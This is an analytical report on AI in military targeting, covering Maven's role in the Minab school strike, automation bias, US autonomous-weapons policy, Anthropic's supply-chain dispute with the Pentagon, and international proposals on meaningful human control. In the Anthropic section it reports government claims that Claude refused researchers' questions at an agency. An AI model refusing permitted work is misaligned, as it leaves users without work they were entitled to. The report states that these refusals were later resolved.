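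Much of the data on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so such warnings may have been too common to make the school stand out. But analysts might still have had time to check every flagged site. If 500 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and each took an hour to check, 50 analysts could have finished in ten hours. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets differs from rushing to respond to an attack, especially when a country goes to war by choice.

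Central Command had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school before the strike, though the rules did not require such a review.

Accounts of AI's role in the school strike have changed. In March, officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed the people who had built the target lists. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the school had been misclassified in the data entered into Maven, which then recommended it as a target for the first day. They added that some staff had relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software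 was at fault.

No published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself or mistook it for a military building. The school's classification as a military building was years old, and people had failed to correct it. Bloomberg reports that Maven contributed to the strike because it passed on the error and staff trusted it to catch such errors. This account is credible because the reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, but the officials were anonymous, and the Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months.

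It is harder to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven, because human staff can make the same mistake. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers used outdated maps and databases to locate a different building. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence about Minab into decisions at greater speed and scale, with fewer chances to verify it, but did not necessarily create that intelligence. This is the most plausible account of AI's part. To test it, investigators would have to compare the time staff spent on the school with the time they spent on similar targets before they had Maven.

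The law requires an army to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether an analyst or a program drew up the list. A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do this, NDTV reports. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times reports in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### Experiments on automation bias

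The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence may have shown automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft with help from either an AI or a human adviser. They described the adviser to some participants as highly competent and to others as less so. They registered their plan before collecting the data.

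Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. How much people relied on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described.

The result is worrying for a targeting staff, because a short course on a new program could move officers from distrust to overconfidence. But the study compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, and they may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that teaching someone about AI would have this effect. The participants were also members of the public whose decisions put no lives at risk, and officers have more training and more to lose.

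Mary Cummings's missile experiment and the study of Vienna doctors also found that people relied on a program's advice. The study of 64 military medics adds little here because it measured which algorithm they preferred, not how many wrong recommendations they would have caught.

A useful test would have officers review target nominations containing known errors under real working conditions. Suppose 40 officers each review 50 nominations, five of them wrong, and half of the officers get 20 seconds per target while the other half get five minutes. Each group faces 100 errors. If the fast group catches 20 and the slow group catches 60, the extra time helps considerably, provided the slow group doesn't also reject many more good targets.

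### When a person approves every strike

A person can approve every strike and still change almost nothing, like the reviewer in the earlier example who caught 10 of 100 errors. According to the officers, Lavender marked 37,000 of 2.3 million residents as suspects, so it had ruled out more than 98 percent of the population before an officer looked at a name. The officer could remove someone from the list, but had 20 seconds to do so and did not see why the program had chosen that person.

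Commanders were approving target lists they couldn't fully check long before they had such software. But when human analysts compile a list, they have usually spent hours on each target, and the commander can phone one of them to ask about the building next door. The number of analysts also limits the length of the list. Software removes that limit, so the approving officer may be the first person to consider a target, and then has to do the analysts' work as well as check the result.

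Some of the judgment also moved to other people. Officers set Lavender's threshold, and commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept. In the campaign against Iran, somebody decided which old records analysts would update first. These decisions affected thousands of cases, but they aren't recorded in the approval of an individual strike.

Armies could show how much the approver contributes by keeping a few records. Little of this information is public for either war:

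| Record | Lavender | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | About 20 seconds, by one officer's estimate | Not published |
| Rejections | No count | Not published |
| Independent checks | Mainly whether the target was a man | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school |
| Errors in a sample | About 10 percent | Not published |

Each record is easy to misread on its own. An average review time of five minutes could mean that officers spent five minutes on every target, or 50 minutes on a tenth of them and no time on the rest, so an army should record the time spent on each target. A low rejection rate could result from good nominations or careless reviewers. To find out which, the army could add known errors to the list, with safeguards to prevent an attack on them, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding false images of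 weapons to real X-rays.

A second reviewer, like a second Patriot battery, adds little without a separate source of information. Two people who open the same database entry for Minab will both see a Revolutionary Guards facility, while an analyst with a recent satellite image would see a playground. The log should therefore record what each reviewer looked at, along with the time and the decision.

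### Software that catches errors

Supporters of these systems can reply that a computer should catch errors like the one at Minab. The analyst's note existed, and a program could have searched every connected system for notes about each target, which no human staff could do for 1,000 sites in a few days. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that such platforms can flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks.

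A checking program could greatly reduce the time people spend reviewing targets. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, and the program flags 16 of them along with 49 of the 980 correct ones. At half an hour each, people would need about 33 hours to examine the 65 flagged targets, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. But the program would miss four wrong targets, and a reviewer who assumes unflagged targets are correct would approve them. The program is most useful if staff also examine a random sample of the unflagged targets.

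The checking program can be useful even if it is less accurate than a person. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven was about 60 percent accurate and human analysts 84 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.40 × 0.16, or 6.4 percent, of cases. People could then look for errors in the cases where the two disagree. But this fails if the analyst and the program use the same outdated record.

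Central Command has adopted this approach. After the strike, it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has changed its software so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. 72news.ru, a Russian news site relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of adjustments to Maven, including more data to establish what a building is used for. Some officials and experts privately consider another such strike quite likely.

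If CNN's account is right and commanders approved targets despite warnings that the records were old, better warnings will help only when commanders can't easily ignore them. An army could block a flagged strike until a named officer has looked at a current image and written down why the target is still military. A missile launcher about to fire might justify an exception, but a building that has stood in the same place for ten years would not.

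Cutting back on human checks to save money would undo much of the benefit. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) describes software replacing people. A program can find a mention of a school in millions of records, but when one database lists a naval unit and another lists a school, a person still has to resolve the conflict and needs the authority to stop the strike while doing so.

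## United States rules on human judgment in weapons and targeting

US policy allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, as long as their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon adopted this standard in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and kept it in the 2023 revision. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", quantify it or require a person to approve each attack. In 2026 the president ordered a new version, a Senate committee voted to put the standard into law, and an AI company that wanted a stricter limit sued the Pentagon.

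### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised text of the directive, classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
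- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

Suppose an operator sees six tanks at a crossroads and sends a drone to attack them. The tanks are a specific group, so the drone is semi-autonomous. If she tells the same drone to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres, it is autonomous, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group.

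The boundary is less clear when targets can move. Tanks driving at 5 metres a second could be 3 kilometres away after ten minutes, and another column could have taken their place. A homing weapon that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics to maximise the probability that its seeker will find only the selected targets, but the directive doesn't specify how high that probability has to be.

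Systems from the earlier cases would probably fall into these categories:

| System | Category | Senior review needed |
|---|---|---|
| AMRAAM missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone finishing an attack on a vehicle its pilot has locked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
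| Drone searching an area for tanks | Autonomous | Yes |
| Program that lists targets for officers to approve | Probably not a weapon system | No |

The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapon systems. It therefore doesn't cover DARPA's algorithms for triage and network defence, and it most likely doesn't cover Maven, the targeting software used against Iran. A program that recommends a thousand targets in a day may not need the approval from senior officials that a drone needs to pick one tank by itself, because officers formally select the targets the program recommends.

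### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment, which they can do long before an attack. If the Pentagon considers it enough for a commander to decide where and when to send drones that search for tanks, the commander meets the standard without seeing any of the vehicles the drones hit. The delegation share for individual targets could then be 100 percent.

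The directive requires only that designers reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this doesn't mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires can't protect anyone, but outsiders can't tell whether a weapon meets the standard unless they know what level the Pentagon accepted. The Pentagon may have numerical limits elsewhere, since one of its under secretaries oversees research priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions.

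One of the more specific design rules requires controls to show clearly what operators need to do and what the system will do. Patriot's controls failed to do this in 2003, when a director who meant only to ready his launchers caused one to fire at an F/A-18. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get operator input before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to stop.

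### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval at two points:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that it allows appropriate human judgment, takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and has a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
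2. Before the armed forces put the weapon into operational use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials check the test results, the training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review, though they still go through testing and legal review. The first and broadest exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons. The second covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for ordinary control. The third is similar but covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The fourth covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

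The defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that select materiel (equipment) as targets. A gun that automatically shoots at soldiers approaching a base would need the review. But equipment can have people inside it, like the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. This could cause problems for drones like those in Ukraine, whose recognition software needs constant retraining. The directive requires testers to confirm that the military can quickly reprogram such algorithms, but it doesn't define how much retraining counts as a substantial change. Under a strict interpretation, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to review every update, while a loose one would allow a weapon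 to become very different from the version they approved.

The review's effect is hard to judge. No weapon was known to have gone through it in 2019, according to a report to Congress cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. The military may not have proposed any weapon that needed review, or may have kept the reviews secret. Human Rights Watch also reports that a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons when campaigners asked in January 2023.

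The 2023 revision did little to change the standard. In the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core of the policy as unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it, so the public knows its wording only from press reports. Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported on it in June.

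A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates actions, and envisions a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

A person could still be in the loop if AI initiated strikes, because initiating a strike is different from approving it. The passages Bloomberg quotes mention monitoring but don't specify whether the person would have to approve a strike, could only stop it, or could only watch.

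The doctrine also warns the military, according to Bloomberg, to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever tools they use. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm, though it isn't clear whether this reflects the strike on the school in Minab.

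A warning about over-reliance on AI is hard to act on without a limit on how much one person monitors. Suppose AI initiates 60 actions an hour and each takes three minutes to check. One person can check only 20 an hour, so the other 40 will go ahead unchecked unless two more people are on duty.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. It is harder to reconcile with existing air defences, because Patriot and the Phalanx gun can already select and fire at targets without a human approving each shot. The official may not have counted their older software as AI, or may have considered switching on the automatic mode to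 be the critical decision.

### The president's order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons that reflects AI's growing capabilities, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue the update.

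The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new directive by late November. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best public guide to the policy.

The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what might change. It directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon could meet that condition by following an authorised commander's orders, even if nobody reviewed its individual targets.

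Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, proposed a more demanding test at a conference in Florida. According to the Associated Press, he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but people would need to be confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". His test concerns reliability, so a weapon might pass it with no human in the loop if testers could show how often it hit the wrong target.

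### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In January 2026 it asked to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

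Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons after the necessary reviews. But it was narrow enough to allow Claude's reported work in Maven, ranking targets in Iran, as long as people made the final decisions. It therefore did not address officers who approve a program's targets without checking them properly.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label intended to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results:

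| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create a supply chain risk under the law in question | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it responded to the refusal of a contract term |
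| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from defence contracts despite the injunction. The court was interpreting a broader law than the California court, so it did not reject that court's reasoning, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

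The government argued that a supplier should not control military operations. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

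Anthropic argued that the designation lacked evidence and was retaliation for its safety limits. The California court described the government's record as "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the reported refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. In October, 17 former national security officials backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that AI developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

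The Pentagon's concern about refusals is serious, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. A limit written into a contract gives some warning, and the Pentagon can buy another product for the excluded use. But the limit has to be clear. If "fully autonomous weapons" included a ship's automatic defences, Anthropic's terms would exclude a use that many armed forces have accepted for decades. If the term left those defences out, the contract would need to specify where defence ends. Even a precise contract would bind only one supplier, so a limit on all US weapons would have to come from the government or Congress.

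On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The case concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so even a victory for Anthropic would not settle how much human judgment a weapon needs.

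### The Senate committee's rules

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. The committee largely supported the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

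The draft is more specific than the directive about what human judgment requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. They must receive enough data to monitor the system, and it must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These rules could be hard to apply to jammed drones. If operators must be able to intervene until impact, a drone that has lost its radio link breaks the rule, even if a pilot chose the target. If the drone only has to abort when it loses sight of the target, the same drone might comply. Congress would need to clarify which requirement it meant.

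If the draft's record-keeping rule also covers software that recommends targets, investigators could learn why a program listed a building and what the approving officer had seen. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. To calculate the rates of these events, the Pentagon would also have to record how often it used each system.

The committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too. Most of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee has approved the rules, but they will become binding only if both chambers agree on a final bill and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

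The draft also calls for a command to train forces and develop doctrine for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced a similar body before the bill became law. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that this body is meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technological change.

### New definitions, a legal minimum or flexible standards

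In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them, although he considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. One good reason to keep the present definition is that it depends on what a weapon does, so a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous whether it uses programmed rules from the 1980s or a modern image classifier. A new definition could also weaken oversight. For example, if it covered only weapons that nobody can stop, every operator-supervised weapon would be exempt from the senior review, including those that attack people.

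The case for changing the definitions is stronger for software that recommends targets. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator controls the selection, whether the operator spent an hour studying the target or approved it in two seconds. The Pentagon could fix this without replacing its categories by specifying that an operator has "selected" a target only after checking information that didn't come from the software, and by requiring a review of any software that recommends more targets than staff can check.

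Congress could also set a minimum amount of human involvement. The main advantage of a law is that the executive can't rewrite it in 90 days, whereas the president can order a new directive at any time. A minimum would also give inspectors something to measure. But the right minimum depends on the weapon. ARI proposes five seconds, and excludes some missile defences because that would be too long for them. Five seconds would also be far too short to check whether a building has become a school. Commanders might also treat the legal minimum as all they are required to do.

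A flexible standard lets commanders adapt, for example by switching Patriot out of automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are flying. But almost any decision can look appropriate afterwards under such a standard, especially if nobody wrote down what the commander was supposed to do.

Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the Pentagon to set numerical limits for each weapon. The directive already expects weapons to stay within an intended time and area, so reviewers could specify those limits as part of their approval. Suppose drones search for tanks in a place with five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and their software mistakes 2 percent of such vehicles for tanks. The expected number of false targets is

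vehicles per square kilometre × area × error rate

Across 10 square kilometres, that is 5 × 10 × 0.02, or one false target. Across 40 square kilometres, it is four. Reviewers could limit the area based on how many errors they would accept, and commanders would need a new approval to exceed that limit. The estimate would be only as good as the error rate, which testers would have to measure in conditions like those the army expects when it uses the drones.

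Any of these options would need people to enforce it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of them said their requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were still at an early stage. The office that helps teach the responsible AI principles could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, or about one person for every 100 projects. The Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds,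 according to the Arms Control Association, although the Senate draft would make that office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected.

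## International proposals for grading human control over weapons

Many states and campaigners want international law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. There is no agreed threshold for this, or for the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy. Researchers have proposed ways to set a threshold. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

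### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in papers it circulated from 2013, which called for such control over each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain that diplomats liked the phrase because anyone can understand it and it is vague enough for governments that disagree to share. It also let diplomats set aside the question of which weapons are autonomous and discuss how much control people should have.

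The available definitions of autonomous weapons had been either too narrow or too broad. The British defence ministry's definition covered only systems that understand "higher level intent", so rules based on it would have applied to no existing weapon. The American definition covers Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defence system and arguably even landmines.

In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what meaningful control would require:

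1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The people using it have accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and where it will operate.
3. Someone makes a judgment in time to affect the attack, and can still intervene.
4. Someone is accountable for what happens.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado arguably met Roff and Moyes's third requirement, because they had time to hold their fire. A rule that required only a human decision would have counted this as a controlled attack. It fails Roff and Moyes's first two requirements, because the software misclassified the aircraft and the crew had little other information. Roff and Moyes set no thresholds, though, so an army would still have to decide how predictable a weapon must be and how many seconds count as timely.

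### A level of control for each weapon and setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They consider a Dutch proposal, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, too permissive because the weapon could then choose, by itself, unplanned targets located among civilians. A strict rule for all weapons, however, would forbid rocket defences that few governments object to.

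They propose a set of if–then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the required level of control, using five levels adapted from Sharkey's scale:

| If the weapon | Then the rules require |
|---|---|
| Has no agreed exception (the default) | Level 1 or 2: a person selects the target, with or without a program's suggestions |
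| Attacks military targets that people identified and mapped in advance | Level 3: a person approves each target the program selects |
| Searches for targets in a structured setting where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians | Level 3 |
| Defends a site or vehicle with people in it | Level 4: a person supervises and can override the program |
| Selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement | A ban, because level 5 is never acceptable |

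Features such as loitering over an area, learning from data or operating in a swarm make a weapon less predictable. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat these features as strong reasons to require more human control.

Under these rules, a person must stop the weapon from attacking unlawfully, answer for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. States may agree to an exception only if someone can still do all three at the lower level of control.

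Level 4 is enough for a Phalanx gun on a warship because the gun defends a vessel with people aboard. It may fire at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it. But the fastest missile in the earlier air-defence example left no time for a veto, so against such a missile the gun would really be at level 5. States would have to either forbid that defence or admit that switching on the gun is sometimes the last human decision.

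The appropriate level also depends on the setting. In the Strait of Hormuz, where the Vincennes shot down an airliner, states could require level 3 for anything flying no faster than an airliner and allow level 4 for faster objects. But some anti-ship missiles also fly at an airliner's speed, so the crew would have less time to respond to those.

No exception applies to a drone that circles a city and uses an image classifier to look for armed pickup trucks, because nobody mapped its targets in advance, civilians are everywhere, and it both loiters and relies on learned software. A pilot must choose the truck, either unaided or from several that the software has marked. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has chosen, the drone must abort the attack.

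If the link fails after the pilot has chosen, the drone still satisfies level 1, but nobody can stop an unlawful attack. A sensible rule would also limit how long the drone may continue without the link.

The exception for mapped targets has a more serious weakness. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify the exception by arguing that people have already made the targeting decision during planning. But an outdated database entry could have qualified the school in Minab as a mapped target, so the rule needs a limit on the age of the evidence.

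States that already use automatic defences are unlikely to accept a treaty that forbids these defences until everyone agrees on an exception, so the treaty would probably have to include exceptions for existing weapons from the start. That would slow negotiations, but it would also force governments to specify which weapons they want to keep.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful control without levels. In a 2018 article they set two conditions:

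- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

On this account, adding autonomy can sometimes increase human control, because it can help a weapon track its operator's reasons. Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a truck, the link fails, and an ambulance stops beside the truck. The pilot would want to call off the attack, but the drone continues, so it fails to track the pilot's reasons. If its software detected ambulances and turned the drone away, it would track those reasons better, although nobody would be controlling it at that moment.

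Amoroso and Tamburrini could not accept such a drone if it also chose its own targets, however well it responded to ambulances, because it would be at level 5. Their rule is easier to apply than a tracking requirement, because nobody can list every fact that ought to stop an attack, so a government could always claim that its weapon tracked the relevant reasons. Tracking is still a useful goal for designers, and testers can check parts of it by adding an ambulance to a simulated street and counting how often the drone turns away.

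The tracing condition helps most with target lists. The officer who approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each didn't know why the program had chosen them, so he may not meet the condition. The people who set the program's threshold or approved its use may have understood its errors better, and if so, responsibility traces to them.

### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has called for binding rules since 2021. Its proposal focuses more than the others on limiting the weapon and the surroundings in which it is used. ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A house where fighters are sleeping can be a lawful target only because of how they are using it, so the ICRC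 would not let an autonomous weapon attack it.

The Red Cross has also called for limits on how long a weapon may operate and over how large an area. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN's expert group addressed limits on target types, duration and scope in its 2023 report.

A limit on duration can greatly reduce the number of false targets a weapon finds. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. Suppose a similar drone looked for tanks instead, 20 civilian vehicles an hour drove through its search area, and its software mistook 2 percent of them for tanks. It would find an average of 0.2 false targets in half an hour and 3.6 in nine hours. What the commander knew about the area at launch is also less likely to be out of date if the flight is short.

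These limits are easier to write into an order than "meaningful control," but they can't replace a judgment about the attack. A drone that flies for ten minutes over a crowded market can do more harm than one that flies all day over an empty desert.

### Arguments about delegating killing

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an army shouldn't use a weapon unless it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. If an autonomous weapon chooses the wrong target, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who warned that this could happen, or the commander, who couldn't control the choice. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because nobody can punish it. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and everyone involved may lack all three.

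Sparrow's argument proves less than it seems to. A commander who knows that a weapon mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and sends it into heavy traffic anyway, can fairly be blamed for taking that risk. The responsibility gap covers only deaths that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and such deaths already happen in war, for example when a guided missile malfunctions. Human control doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a death either, since American investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case. The argument is strongest against weapons whose errors nobody has measured, and it is a good reason to ban those.

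The objection from human dignity is that only a human being should decide to kill another, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, called this a "moral red line" that better technology can't remove, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

But a gunner who fires at map coordinates never sees the people he kills and may know nothing about them. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, it rules out most artillery, but if a prior human decision to attack is enough, a commander who launches a searching drone has met the requirement. Defenders can reply that it is wrong to let a machine choose which person dies. This narrower claim supports the Red Cross's ban on targeting people and allows missile defences, although it is unclear what it implies about a tank, which has a crew. If machines did prove more accurate, leaving the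 choice to humans would also mean that human error killed additional civilians, who have dignity as well.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, suggested early in the debate that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they lack the fear, anger and frustration that lead soldiers to kill unlawfully. An army could also program them to fire only under cautious rules. But Arkin wrote that "daunting problems" had to be solved first, including telling targets apart, and he didn't assume that anyone would solve them. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that, by his own assessment, present and foreseeable weapons fall short of a trained and conscientious soldier in many situations.

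Better software could weaken that conclusion, but a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot at four cars in 10,000 and a machine at one in 10,000. If the machine is so cheap that the army sets up ten times as many checkpoints, each with the same traffic, wrongful shootings rise from four to ten. A machine that feels no anger will also carry out a massacre if its owner orders one, whereas some soldiers would refuse. Arkin's argument works better for software that can block a soldier's shot than for software that fires by itself. When the soldier and the program both check, a car is wrongly shot at only if both make a mistake.

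### The expert group's text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003.

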